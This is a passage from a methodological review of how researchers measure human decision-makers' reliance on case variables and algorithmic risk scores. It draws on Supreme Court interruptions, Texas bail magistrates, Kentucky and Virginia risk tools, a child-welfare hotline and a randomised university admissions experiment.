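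Shrinkage is harder to justify for r − b than for school effects. The standard formula assumes that the true values are unrelated to the standard errors, but the standard error of r − b falls as reliance approaches zero. Low estimates would therefore look more precise than they are, and the formula would shrink them too little. An analyst can reduce the problem by shrinking each judge's estimated response to the score, such as the gap in release rates, before converting it into reliance. Hull and Kolesár also advise against shrinkage when measuring how much judges vary, testing whether reliance is related to experience, or describing what one particular judge does. Direct estimates are better for those purposes.

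### Bounds when part of the record is missing

Sampling error shrinks as the record grows, but errors from missing data may not. Vebman illustrates this with a simulated admissions office that receives 10,000 applications. The researchers learn outcomes only from the 8,313 applicants who answer a survey, and the others may have had different outcomes.

The admissions officer subtracts 2 points for one racial group, adds 1 point for one sex, adds a fifth of the test score, which runs from 0 to 10, and requires a total of at least 2.2. She therefore admits only applicants of the favoured race and sex who score at least 6. About 86% of applicants reach that score, so it seldom decides the outcome. Across all applicants, the rule implies a reliance of 0.18 on sex, 0.13 on race and 0.04 on the test score. Race has twice the weight of sex in the formula, but half of the applicants belong to the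 favoured race and only 30% to the favoured sex, so sex decides the outcome more often.

The researchers don't know the rule, so they use logistic regression to estimate the admission rate among respondents with given characteristics. They then consider the two extremes for non-respondents. If none of them got in, the true rate is 0.83 times the estimate. If all of them did, it is 0.17 higher than that. So if the estimated rate for some group of applicants is 1, the true rate is between 0.83 and 1. Vebman turns these limits into bounds on r with the method described earlier.

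The resulting intervals for race and sex both lie entirely above the one for the test score, but they overlap each other. The researchers can conclude that, among respondents, the officer relies more on race and on sex than on the test score, but they can't tell from the intervals alone whether the officer relies more on race or on sex. A search for the largest and smallest possible difference between those two values might still settle this, because a single decision function has to produce both.

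The bounds apply the overall response rate to every kind of applicant, which is safe only if every kind responds equally often. If half of some group responded and all of those respondents got in, the group's true admission rate could be as low as 0.5, well below the bounds of 0.83 and 1. The simulation avoids this error because admission and response are unrelated among applicants with the same characteristics, but the researchers are assumed not to know that. The response rule printed in the paper also implies a response rate of about 41%, not 83%. At 41%, the bounds on each admission rate would be 59 percentage points apart instead of 17, and the test score might no longer rank clearly last.

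Bounds on r are enough to rank variables for one officer, but not to compare officers or judges, because missing data also leave each person's baseline, b, uncertain. Suppose a judge's release rate is between 20% and 40% for unfavourable scores and between 60% and 80% for favourable ones, and the two scores are equally common. Then r is between 0.26 and 0.34, and b is between 0.16 and 0.24. Because b is lowest when r is highest, r − b could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18, a range twice as wide as the one for r. The analyst has to calculate r − b for each possible decision function and report the lowest and highest results.

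## What court records show about individual judges

Two studies have tested the method on real court records by measuring what individual judges rely on, but neither measured reliance on an algorithm's predictions. Vebman measured how much US Supreme Court Justices rely on a lawyer's gender, experience and side of the case when they interrupt. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured which facts about a defendant matter to bail magistrates in Texas.

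### Interruptions at the Supreme Court

At an oral argument, a lawyer for each side addresses the Justices, who may interrupt at any time. Vebman divided transcripts since 1982, in which two dashes or two dots mark an interruption, into exchanges of at least four turns between one Justice and one lawyer. He treats the number of interruptions per 1,000 words the lawyer speaks in each exchange as the decision. The median ranges from 2.2 for Justice Blackmun to 11.0 for Justice Breyer.

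Vebman reports 677,294 chunks with an average of 59 words, but this is probably a count of single turns. *Let Me Just Interrupt You* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found 776,193 single turns in the same archive but only about 65,000 chunks, with a median of 296 words. Vebman built on an earlier draft of that paper. *Heard or Halted?* (Tong, 2025) also analysed far fewer chunks, 12,663 for 2010–2019. If the total is about 65,000, the 21 Justices have about 3,000 chunks each on average, not 32,000, so chance matters more than it would with Vebman's total.

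The three variables are the advocate's gender, the advocate's experience (the number of arguments since 1982, apparently including later ones) and alignment, which is whether the Justice eventually voted for the advocate's side. These variables are better suited to shuffling than a risk score is. For example, the correlation between gender and alignment is only −0.004, so giving an advocate someone else's gender rarely creates an implausible combination.

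For each Justice, Vebman fitted a regression of the interruption rate on the three variables, shuffled one variable at a time and subtracted the baseline. His group loss adds up the Justices' squared errors, so Proposition 10 lets him compare the differences between Justices. Eleven Justices rely most on gender, seven on alignment and three on experience. These are some of his results:

| Justice | Gender coefficient | r − b, gender | r − b, experience | r − b, alignment |
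|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | −4.07 | 6.19 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Brennan | 2.07 | 2.02 | −0.01 | 0.83 |
| Roberts | 1.23 | 1.03 | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Scalia | 1.24 | 0.72 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Powell | −1.71 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Kavanaugh | −0.34 | 0.19 | 1.17 | 0.92 |
| Sotomayor | 0.03 | −0.002 | 0.02 | 1.13 |
| Marshall | 0.24 | −0.05 | 0.77 | −0.12 |

The gender coefficient is the number of extra interruptions per 1,000 words when the advocate is a woman. Thomas has by far the highest reliance on gender, but his coefficient is negative, so he interrupts women less. Vebman calls Thomas's estimate unreliable because Thomas very rarely interrupts anyone. Scalia and Powell have nearly the same reliance, although Scalia interrupts women more and Powell interrupts them less.

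### Impossible values and the choice of regression

Marshall's reliance on gender is −0.05, although r can't be smaller than b under squared loss. Ten of the 63 values in Vebman's full results are negative. He attributes them to errors in the estimated decision function, and the type of regression he chose can produce such errors.

The theory requires f to be the average decision. Ordinary least squares estimates that average if the regression has the right form, but a few extreme exchanges can dominate the estimate. One advocate, for example, had two chunks with a rate of 500 interruptions per 1,000 words. Vebman therefore used Huber regression, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. This makes the estimates less sensitive to outliers but can move them away from the average when the errors are skewed. Interruption rates are skewed, with a mean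 of 10.7 and a median of 6.8.

Feng and Wu (2020), in *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression*, prove that Huber regression with a fixed cut-off between small and large errors can miss the conditional average even with unlimited data. *Adaptive Huber Regression* (2017) traces the same bias to the combination of robust fitting and asymmetric errors, and shows that a higher cut-off reduces the bias but protects less against outliers. In Feng and Wu's example, the estimate is wrong by the same amount in every case, so the error would cancel from r − b. But if the rates for women are more lopsided or more spread out than those for men, the errors for the two groups differ and the gender coefficient changes.

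The effect on reliance is easy to work out. Let β_H be the Huber coefficient on gender and β_O the least-squares one. If gender is unrelated to the other two variables, expanding the squares in r̂ and b̂ gives

r̂ − b̂ ≈ 2 β_H β_O Var(S),

where S is now the advocate's gender. When the two coefficients agree, this is the earlier formula 2β²Var(S). For Marshall, they have opposite signs, so the product is negative. If Vebman had used least squares for everything, none of the 63 values could have been negative.

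The same mismatch can make values too high. A variable with two values has a variance of at most 0.25, so a coefficient of 1.23 implies a reliance of at most 0.76, but Roberts's figure is 1.03.

Vebman concludes that gender has a smaller effect than Cai and colleagues found. His estimates from Huber regression are consistently closer to zero than the raw differences between women and men, but his least-squares estimates, which control for the same variables, are often further from zero. The choice of regression therefore explains the smaller effects better than the added controls do. Huber regression gives less weight to the exchanges with the most interruptions, so women could face a small disadvantage in typical exchanges and a larger one on average.

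### How far to trust the ranking of Justices

Vebman gives confidence intervals for the gender coefficients but not for reliance. He reports, for example, that Sotomayor relies more on alignment (1.13) than Roberts does on gender (1.03). Without intervals, readers cannot tell whether the 0.10 gap is due to chance. A bootstrap could supply the intervals, preferably by resampling whole arguments, since chunks from the same argument share an advocate and a legal dispute.

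Cai and colleagues excluded Justices with 1,000 chunks or fewer. This removed Thomas, Brennan and Powell, who have three of the five highest values for gender in Vebman's results. The rest of the ranking looks more reliable. Among the 15 remaining Justices, Vebman's top four are Roberts, Scalia, O'Connor and Kennedy. The same four stand out in Cai and colleagues' simpler comparison of average rates, where they interrupt women between 1.65 and 2.18 more times per 1,000 words than they interrupt men, though the order within the four differs. Both studies use the same transcripts, so the agreement is evidence that the result holds under a different method, but it is not independent confirmation.

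Justices can also rank as more reliant on gender just because they interrupt more. For example, Blackmun and Breyer might average 2.2 and 11.0 interruptions per 1,000 words, hear the same mix of advocates, and each interrupt women 10% more than men. Breyer's gap would then be five times Blackmun's, and his reliance 25 times as high. Vebman's actual reliance figures are 0.45 for Breyer and 0.18 for Blackmun, which makes Breyer look more reliant on gender. Yet Breyer's coefficient of 1.03 is only 9% of his median rate, while Blackmun's 0.83 is 38% of his. Vebman's results table doesn't list the baselines, so readers can't rescale the values.

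### Bail hearings in Harris County

The second study covers decisions closer to those that risk scores are meant to inform. Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, changed its bail system under a 2019 legal settlement. The court-appointed ODonnell Monitor (2026) reports that most people arrested for misdemeanours now go free promptly without a bail hearing. A hearing officer still decides cases that may involve a risk to public safety, such as family violence or repeated drunk driving.

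Manchanda and colleagues analysed 22,361 of these cases from 2020 to early 2025, decided by 21 magistrates. In each case, the magistrate decided whether to grant a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or to demand a secured bond. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases.

For each magistrate, the researchers fitted models made of many small decision trees to 100 resampled versions of the record. They averaged three measures of each variable's importance. Permutation importance shuffles the variable's values across all cases, conditional model reliance shuffles them only among similar cases, and "leave one covariate out" (LOCO) refits the model without the variable.

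Age was among the 15 most important variables for all 21 magistrates, with an average rank of about 3. The number of warrants was on the list for 19 of them, and a new charge while on pretrial release for 15. Whether the defendant was African American was on the list for 12 magistrates, at an average rank of about 11, and family assault for nine. Like Thomas's 6.19, these ranks don't show whether a magistrate treated a group more harshly or more leniently.

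The three measures sometimes rank the same variable very differently. For Magistrate 6, homelessness ranks third under both kinds of shuffling but 33rd under LOCO. A model refitted without homelessness may get much of the same information from other variables, such as a missing address. The number of warrants ranks 15th and 19th under shuffling but second under LOCO. Manchanda and colleagues order each magistrate's variables by the average of the three ranks, which hides these differences.

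Their importance scores also differ from r − b because of two modelling choices. They duplicated cases with the rarer outcome until the two outcomes were balanced, so the scores describe an artificial caseload in which about half of defendants receive personal bonds. They also deliberately overfitted the models, reasoning that they had already removed the noise from the data.

### Deleting the cases that no model explains

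To remove that noise, the researchers first found each magistrate's Rashomon set, which is all the simple decision trees nearly as accurate as the best one. They called a case "unexplainable" if every tree in the set predicted it incorrectly, and deleted those cases before measuring importance. This removed about 18% of cases overall, and between 2% and 33% for individual magistrates.

Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of the deleted cases. All 100 involved a mistake on the form, a criminal matter outside the county, or details that the magistrate knew but the database lacked. In two family assault cases with similar records, the magistrate granted a personal bond in the first but refused it in the second because the violence was worse. The researchers argue that keeping such cases could lead a model to attribute the effects of unrecorded variables to recorded ones.

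But deleting cases can distort the measurement of reliance far more than the noise does. Unrecorded facts presumably also affected cases that the trees predicted correctly, and those cases stay in the data. The deleted cases are by definition those in which the magistrate departed from the pattern, so removing them lowers the baseline, b, and makes the remaining decisions look more closely linked to the recorded variables.

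Two hypothetical magistrates see favourable and unfavourable scores equally often, with nothing else on record. A decision tree predicts release for favourable scores and detention for unfavourable ones, and the analyst deletes every case the tree gets wrong.

| | Magistrate K | Magistrate L |
|---|---|---|
| Release rates, unfavourable and favourable | 30% and 70% | 10% and 60% |
| b before deletion | 0.21 | 0.165 |
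| r − b before deletion | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| Share of cases deleted | 30% | 25% |
| b after deletion | 0 | 0 |
| r − b after deletion | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Before deletion, L relies on the score more than K does. Afterwards, both appear to follow it in every case, and K ranks slightly higher only because K's remaining cases are more evenly split between the two scores. Deletion is also unnecessary for removing noise unrelated to the variable, since subtracting b already does this.

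The same filter affects the finding that magistrates follow simple rules. Before filtering, the best decision tree's accuracy ranged from 61% to 99%. After filtering, a single small tree matched at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

### Consistency within and between magistrates

Manchanda and colleagues also compared a magistrate's decision in one case with the decisions in two similar cases, one handled by the same magistrate and one by another. Decisions by the same magistrate matched 76% of the time, while those by different magistrates matched about 55% of the time, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing.

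That description assumes that chance agreement is 50%. When 82.5% of decisions are refusals, two unrelated decisions match 0.825² + 0.175² = 71% of the time. A figure of 55% would then be worse than chance, which is hard to explain unless at least a third of the decisions compared were grants. The 76% figure is only five percentage points above chance, even after the researchers had deleted the cases that didn't fit each magistrate's pattern.

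The gap between the two figures is still evidence that the choice of magistrate matters, but it doesn't necessarily mean that magistrates rely on different facts. Suppose two magistrates grant personal bonds at random, without looking at the file, one to 10% of defendants and the other to 60%. Two decisions by the same magistrate would match 67% of the time on average, and decisions by different magistrates would match 42% of the time. Yet for both magistrates, reliance above baseline is zero for every variable.

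Applying one magistrate's models to another's cases gives better evidence that magistrates use different decision rules. The models for Magistrate 16 mispredicted about 6% of that magistrate's own decisions, but were wrong much more often about those of Magistrates 1 and 8. The models for Magistrates 4 and 9 gave different predictions for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. The two magistrates did not decide the same cases, so this figure measures disagreement between their models rather than between their actual decisions.

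Magistrates' caseloads also differ. A classifier given only the details of a case could identify the magistrate with a balanced accuracy of 12.7%, compared with 4.8% for guessing. The differences included immigration holds, poverty and some types of offence. Manchanda and colleagues think these differences matter little because age and the number of warrants, which rank highest, appear to be similar across magistrates. Comparing how much magistrates rely on immigration holds would still require a common reference caseload.

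### What the same analysis would need for a risk score

Before a hearing in Harris County, Pretrial Services interviews the defendant and gives the magistrate a report with a recommendation on release. The magistrate must also consider a state report on the defendant's criminal history and court appearances. Manchanda and colleagues include neither the recommendation nor the state report in their list of features. Age or warrants could therefore appear important partly because magistrates follow a recommendation based on those facts.

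To measure reliance on a score, the researchers would need the exact score the magistrate saw before deciding, not one calculated afterwards. They would also need a log of the cases in which the score was unavailable or nobody opened it.

The sample would have to change as well. Manchanda and colleagues excluded more than 34,000 cases that magistrates had settled on paper, most of them by agreeing with Pretrial Services that the defendant should receive a personal bond. That exclusion makes sense for a study of magistrates' own judgement, but a study of reliance on the recommendation would lose many of the cases in which magistrates followed it and keep those in which they did not. The "unexplainable" cases would also have to stay, since the magistrate could have overridden the score in some of them.

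With those data, the researchers could estimate r − b in the usual way, without artificial balancing or deliberate overfitting. If a fixed rule calculated the score from recorded facts, there would still be no overlap, so they would also need score differences unrelated to the defendants, such as those caused by a change in the rule.

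## Natural experiments with deployed algorithms

Accidents and rule changes sometimes alter what decision-makers see without altering the cases they decide. A software fault, for example, may display the wrong score. Economists call these events natural experiments and can use them to study how people respond to a tool, even when a fixed rule computes the score from the case file, because the events cause similar files to appear with different scores or recommendations.

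The comparison is fair only if the two sets of cases would otherwise have led to the same decisions on average. This condition fails if the event affected some kinds of case more than others, or if something else changed at the same time. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compares defendants booked just before and just after a large Texas county suddenly changed its policy on risk scores. People arrested a few days apart should be much alike, but the estimate would include the effect of any other reform that began on the same day.

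Researchers can partly address this problem by adding a comparison group that the event didn't affect. If release rates rise by 20 percentage points where the display changed and by 5 points where it did not, researchers attribute the 15-point difference to the change in display. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that release rates would have changed by the same amount in both groups if the display had stayed the same.

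### Recommendations and predictions

Some tools only report a defendant's risk level, such as "moderate". Others also recommend that the judge release him. That recommendation involves a policy judgement, since the same prediction is compatible with many recommendations. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that most studies measure the effects of predictions and recommendations together. Kentucky introduced the two at different times, which makes it possible to separate their effects.

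In early 2011, a pretrial officer in Kentucky phoned a judge within 24 hours of an arrest to describe the case, and the judge decided within minutes. The officer had already scored the defendant from 0 to 24 points. The officer could tell the judge the risk level, which was low for 0–5 points, moderate for 6–13 and high for 14–24, but not the points. From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring formula. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

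The law called for much more leniency than judges had been showing. About 90% of defendants were at the low or moderate level, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of all cases.

Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. She excluded many minor offences because the law also required police to stop making arrests for them, which would have changed the mix of defendants. The rate of lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants.

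For marginal cases, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off, a risk score of 14. After the law took effect, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive a lenient decision. The recommendation doesn't explain all of this gap, because defendants just above the cut-off also carried the "high" label and more often had a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of defendants scoring 14 who received lenient decisions.

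The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had not heard the level before the law, part of the 6.2 points is an effect of the prediction. Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not, to estimate how often they had heard it. The gap at the cut-off was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If the label had the same effect whenever judges heard it, they had heard it in 7.9/9.9, or 80%, of cases before the law.

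Let L be the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high". The law extended that effect to the remaining 20% of cases, so the effect of the recommendation alone is

6.2 − 0.2L.

Because the old gap was 6.5 points, L is at most 6.5/0.8 = 8.1 points. The recommendation therefore raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or roughly 30–40%.

This range leaves out sampling error, which could be large because the data cover less than three months before the law. The 80% figure depends on the difference between 7.9 and 9.9, which is not statistically significant. If judges had heard the level in only 60% of cases, the lower end of the range would be 1.9 points instead of 4.6. Albright's 2024 version of the paper reported a 50% increase for marginal cases, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

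A second test gives better evidence that the recommendation had an effect of its own. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the tool's risk factors. Lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, even though judges didn't need a label to know that these defendants were low-risk. Judges who used the tool only for information would have had no reason to change their decisions. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets judges share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime.

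Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found a similarly large effect in the opposite direction. In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its tool so that it never recommended release, and releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Albright notes that the agency changed the predictions at the same time, so this case can't separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the predictions. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release, so the fall wasn't due only to the officers' own reliance on the tool.

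### Cut-offs in Virginia sentencing

Researchers can use a cut-off to measure the effect of a recommendation without relying on a change over time. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used this approach in Virginia, which introduced a risk score for many nonviolent felonies statewide in July 2002. The state chose a cut-off intended to identify the quarter of defendants with the lowest risk. If a defendant scored below it, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative to jail or prison. The exact score was on a later page.

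Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score barely changes at the cut-off, so this is mainly an effect of the box. It reflects prosecutors' decisions as well as judges', because most felony cases in Virginia ended in guilty pleas and prosecutors knew the score while they negotiated.

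Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones before and after the tool was introduced, and found no net change in incarceration for nonviolent offences. Sentences became shorter for low scorers and longer for high scorers, and these effects cancelled out, so the total number of people in custody would not have shown either change.

Judges also relied on the score more for some defendants than for others. Youth counted heavily toward a high risk score, but judges traditionally treat it as a reason for leniency. After the tool arrived, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones, compared with the 15 points that full compliance would have produced. In the journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret these systematic departures as a sign that judges had other objectives. The results describe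 the first years of a tool that Virginia revised in 2013, and judges seemed to use it less over time even then.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A faulty display seems to offer an even more direct test, because the decision-maker sees the wrong score for the case. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied such a fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home scored 18 or more, the tool flagged the case, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

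For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete information. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or nearly so. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including the period before the tool was introduced.

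Workers clearly used information other than the score. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. But this comparison holds the displayed score roughly constant, so it provides little evidence of how strongly workers responded to that score.

Measuring reliance requires similar cases with different displayed scores. Among cases that should have had a flag, workers investigated about the same proportion whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The displayed score therefore appeared to have almost no effect. Yet the investigation rate for these cases rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterward, and De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this increase to the tool.

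The nature of the fault may explain the conflict. A false zero could only affect a family that had something on record, and the largest errors may have occurred in families with the most worrying records. Workers could still read those records in the county's database, so they would have investigated many of these families whatever score they saw. This would hide the effect of showing them a low score.

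Mistaken flags are equally hard to interpret. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those that should not have been flagged. Workers who ignored the flags would show the same pattern, because the wrongly flagged families were at lower risk. In a later paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used regression analysis and found a slight tendency to follow the flags too readily. Part of that tendency may be reluctance to ask a supervisor for approval.

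The corrected scores also have a weakness. Some differed from the displayed ones because the records had changed since the call, for example when the county identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator. If an investigation led to the change, the corrected score partly depends on the worker's decision to investigate. The researchers think such changes had little effect on most scores.

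Clerical errors unrelated to the case would be better evidence. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied mistakes in calculating recommended sentences in Maryland. According to a summary by De-Arteaga and colleagues, for violent offences judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high. Reliance can therefore depend on whether a recommendation is too low or too high, and a single average would hide that difference.

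### Override rates

Most courts have no algorithm fault or score cut-off that analysts can use as a natural experiment, so analysts often use the override rate, the share of recommendations that the decision-maker does not follow. Calculating it requires only the recommendations and final decisions. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges in Kentucky and Virginia varied greatly in how closely they followed recommendations. A low override rate does not necessarily show high reliance, because decision-makers might have made the same decisions without the recommendations.

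Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The overall override rate was 18%, close to the rate for release recommendations, because these made up about 84% of the total. With the same two override rates but an even split of recommendations, the overall rate would have been 33%.

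Hausman reports rates of 57% for Virginia's recommendations to divert defendants from custody and 27% for those against it. Comparing these with the city's rates wouldn't show which judges relied more on their tool, because the rates also depend on where each tool's designer set the cut-off.

The override rate, unlike the adoption rate on disagreement, counts every agreement as compliance, even if the judge would have made the same decision without the algorithm. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges followed 46% of the recommendations to detain. But at the point where the recommendation switched from release to detention, the release rate fell by only about 14 percentage points. Many of the detentions that matched the recommendation would probably have happened without it.

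Recommendations can also have a large effect even when judges override most of them. In Kentucky, the law raised the share of decisions that matched the new recommendations by 15 points from 31%, which implies that judges still overrode about 54% of them. Without the law, judges would have made the opposite decision in about 69% of the same cases.

### Equal responses and unequal override rates

Judge Q releases 90% of defendants when the tool recommends release and 70% when it recommends detention. Judge W is stricter and releases 70% and 50%. Assuming the defendants recommended for release and those recommended for detention are otherwise alike, a recommendation to release rather than detain raises each judge's release rate by 20 percentage points.

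| Share of recommendations that are for release | Judge Q's override rate | Judge W's override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 52% | 44% |

W appears to rely on the tool much less than Q in the first row, but more than Q in the last. Caseload alone can also change the override rate. If Q moved from a court like the one in the first row to one like that in the second row, her override rate would double without any change in how she responds.

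To see why, let p be the share of recommendations that are for release, c the judge's release rate after a recommendation to detain, and τ the effect of a recommendation to release instead. The judge overrides a share 1 − c − τ of the recommendations to release and a share c of the others, so

override rate = p(1 − c − τ) + (1 − p)c = p(1 − τ) + c(1 − 2p).

The last term contains the judge's general leniency, c. Greater leniency lowers the override rate when most recommendations are for release and raises it when most are for detention. It has no effect only if the two kinds of recommendation are equally common.

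Reliance above baseline doesn't have this problem. Under squared loss it is 2p(1 − p)τ², which doesn't contain c, so Q and W have the same value in every row. It does depend on the caseload, and it can indicate the opposite change in reliance from the override rate. For Q, it rises from 0.011 in the first row to 0.020 in the second, even though her override rate also rises, which would suggest less reliance.

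Judges vary widely in leniency in practice. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. With the city's mix of recommendations, a judge who ignored the tool and released a random 95% of defendants would have an override rate of 19%, almost the same as the actual average. If such a judge released a random 70% instead, the rate would be 36%.

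A judge can also override recommendations while following the scores exactly. Suppose she detains only the 5% of defendants with the highest scores, although the tool recommends detaining the top 16%. She overrides the tool in 11% of cases, but only because she wants to release more people. Angelova and colleagues separate this kind of override from disagreement about who is risky by moving the algorithm's cut-off until it would release the same share of defendants as the judge. They then compare rates of missed court dates and new arrests. An analyst could instead count the remaining disagreements. This judge would have none, while a judge who detained a random 5% of defendants would disagree with the adjusted algorithm in 9.5% of cases.

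Changes over time in how often people follow an algorithm's recommendations are ambiguous in the same way. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. They may have relied more on the algorithm in those weeks, or they may have become stricter with all defendants, which would also lead them to follow more recommendations to detain. Comparing the change in detention rates for high-risk and low-risk defendants would help separate these explanations.

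### When random assignment of cases helps

If a court assigns cases to judges at random, every judge receives a similar mix of recommendations, files and private information, so a large difference between two judges' override rates reflects the judges rather than their cases. The analyst can also compare judges' r − b without constructing a reference caseload.

Courts rarely assign cases to judges at random across the whole court. The mid-Atlantic city's bail court is open day and night, with a core group of judges working weekday shifts and others covering nights and weekends. Defendants arrested on a Saturday night may differ from those arrested on a Tuesday morning. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare judges within the same kind of shift and period, where they found that recorded case characteristics were balanced across judges. Their adjustment assumes that a change of shift affects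 every judge's release rate equally.

Judges' override rates also differ partly by chance. The average judge in that study had about 610 cases, including roughly 100 recommendations to detain. With an override rate of 54% on those recommendations, the standard error of a judge's rate would be about 5 percentage points, which would make it impossible to rank many of the judges reliably.

Even with random assignment, a judge's leniency affects the override rate. Random assignment puts Judges Q and W in the same row of the table, but their override rates still differ in the first and third rows. The analyst should compare how much each judge's release rate changes with the recommendation, which is 20 percentage points for both.

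In real records, randomly assigning cases to judges doesn't make high-scoring defendants similar to low-scoring ones, so a judge who responds only to the criminal record behind the score could show the same 20-point gap. Measuring the score's effect still requires variation in the score or recommendation that is unrelated to the defendant.

Similar cases just above and below a cut-off receive different recommendations, which lets researchers estimate each judge's reliance separately. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how much leniency changed at Virginia's cut-off for each judge, to find the courts where the recommendation for diversion increased leniency most. They found that introducing the tool widened racial disparities in those courts, but found no such effect across the state as a whole. Each judge has few cases near a cut-off, so these estimates are better for sorting judges into broad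 groups than for ranking them individually. Randomising the displayed score would provide usable variation in many more of each judge's cases.

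## Field experiments that randomise the prediction shown

During the 2021–22 admissions round, a highly selective US university randomised which of two scores its admissions officers saw beside each application. Lee and colleagues designed the experiment and analysed all 19,545 applications. Randomisation should make the two groups of applicants similar, even in their essays and recommendation letters, so a difference in admission rates must come from the score shown or from chance.

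The university had introduced the scores after test-optional policies left officers with fewer test results and more applications. Two models predicted each applicant's chance of admission from grades, courses, essays, activities and other parts of the application. Officers saw the prediction as a decile from 1 to 10. They could use it to help decide which applications to read first, or ignore it.

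The two models used the same method and features, but Model 1 was trained on one earlier year of applicants and Model 2 on two. In a validation test, Model 1 ranked a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one 86.9% of the time, and Model 2 did so 87.8%. But the models gave different deciles to 73.2% of the applicants in the experiment, and the average gap for those applicants was about two deciles. Officers did not know which model had produced the score they saw.

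### How the coin toss identifies the score effect

Call an applicant's higher score H and the lower one L. D(H) is the decision the officers would make if they saw the higher score, and D(L) the decision if they saw the lower one, with admission counted as 1. The score effect is

E[D(H) − D(L) | the two scores differ].

The coin toss splits applicants who received an 8 from Model 1 and a 5 from Model 2 into two similar groups. Officers see an 8 for one group and a 5 for the other. The difference between the groups' admission rates estimates the effect of showing an 8 instead of a 5 for that kind of applicant. Applicants with identical scores from both models provide no information about the effect of the score shown, because the coin toss doesn't change what officers see.

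Lee and colleagues make this comparison separately for applicants whom Model 1 favoured and those whom Model 2 favoured, then average the two results.

| Applicants | Number | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Effect (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 higher | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Model 2 higher | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
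| All disagreements | 14,305 | 4.38% | 3.96% | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Weighting each group by its share of the disagreements gives an estimate of 0.501 × 0.29 + 0.499 × 0.56 = 0.42 percentage points. With a fair coin, comparing everyone shown their higher score with everyone shown their lower score would give nearly the same answer, but the weighting removes any chance imbalance in the mix of the two groups.

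### How large an effect remains possible

The 95% confidence interval is 0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33, or −0.23 to 1.07 percentage points. Only 3.96% of these applicants were admitted when the lower score was shown, so relative to that rate the interval runs from a 6% fall to a 27% rise.

Lee and colleagues describe the officers' decisions as "largely invariant" to the choice of score. The data rule out anything like automatic obedience, but they are consistent with a score two deciles higher improving an applicant's chances by a quarter, which most applicants would care about. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.9 points or more.

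In the same data, admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, whichever model supplied it. Lee and colleagues treat this rise as a sign that the scores influenced decisions, but it is weak evidence. The models were trained to predict this university's past decisions from much of the material that officers read, so their scores would track admissions even if nobody looked at them. A better check would compare this rise with the rise in admission rates along the score that officers did not see. If seeing a score mattered much, the displayed score would predict admission noticeably better than the hidden one.

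### Results by size of disagreement

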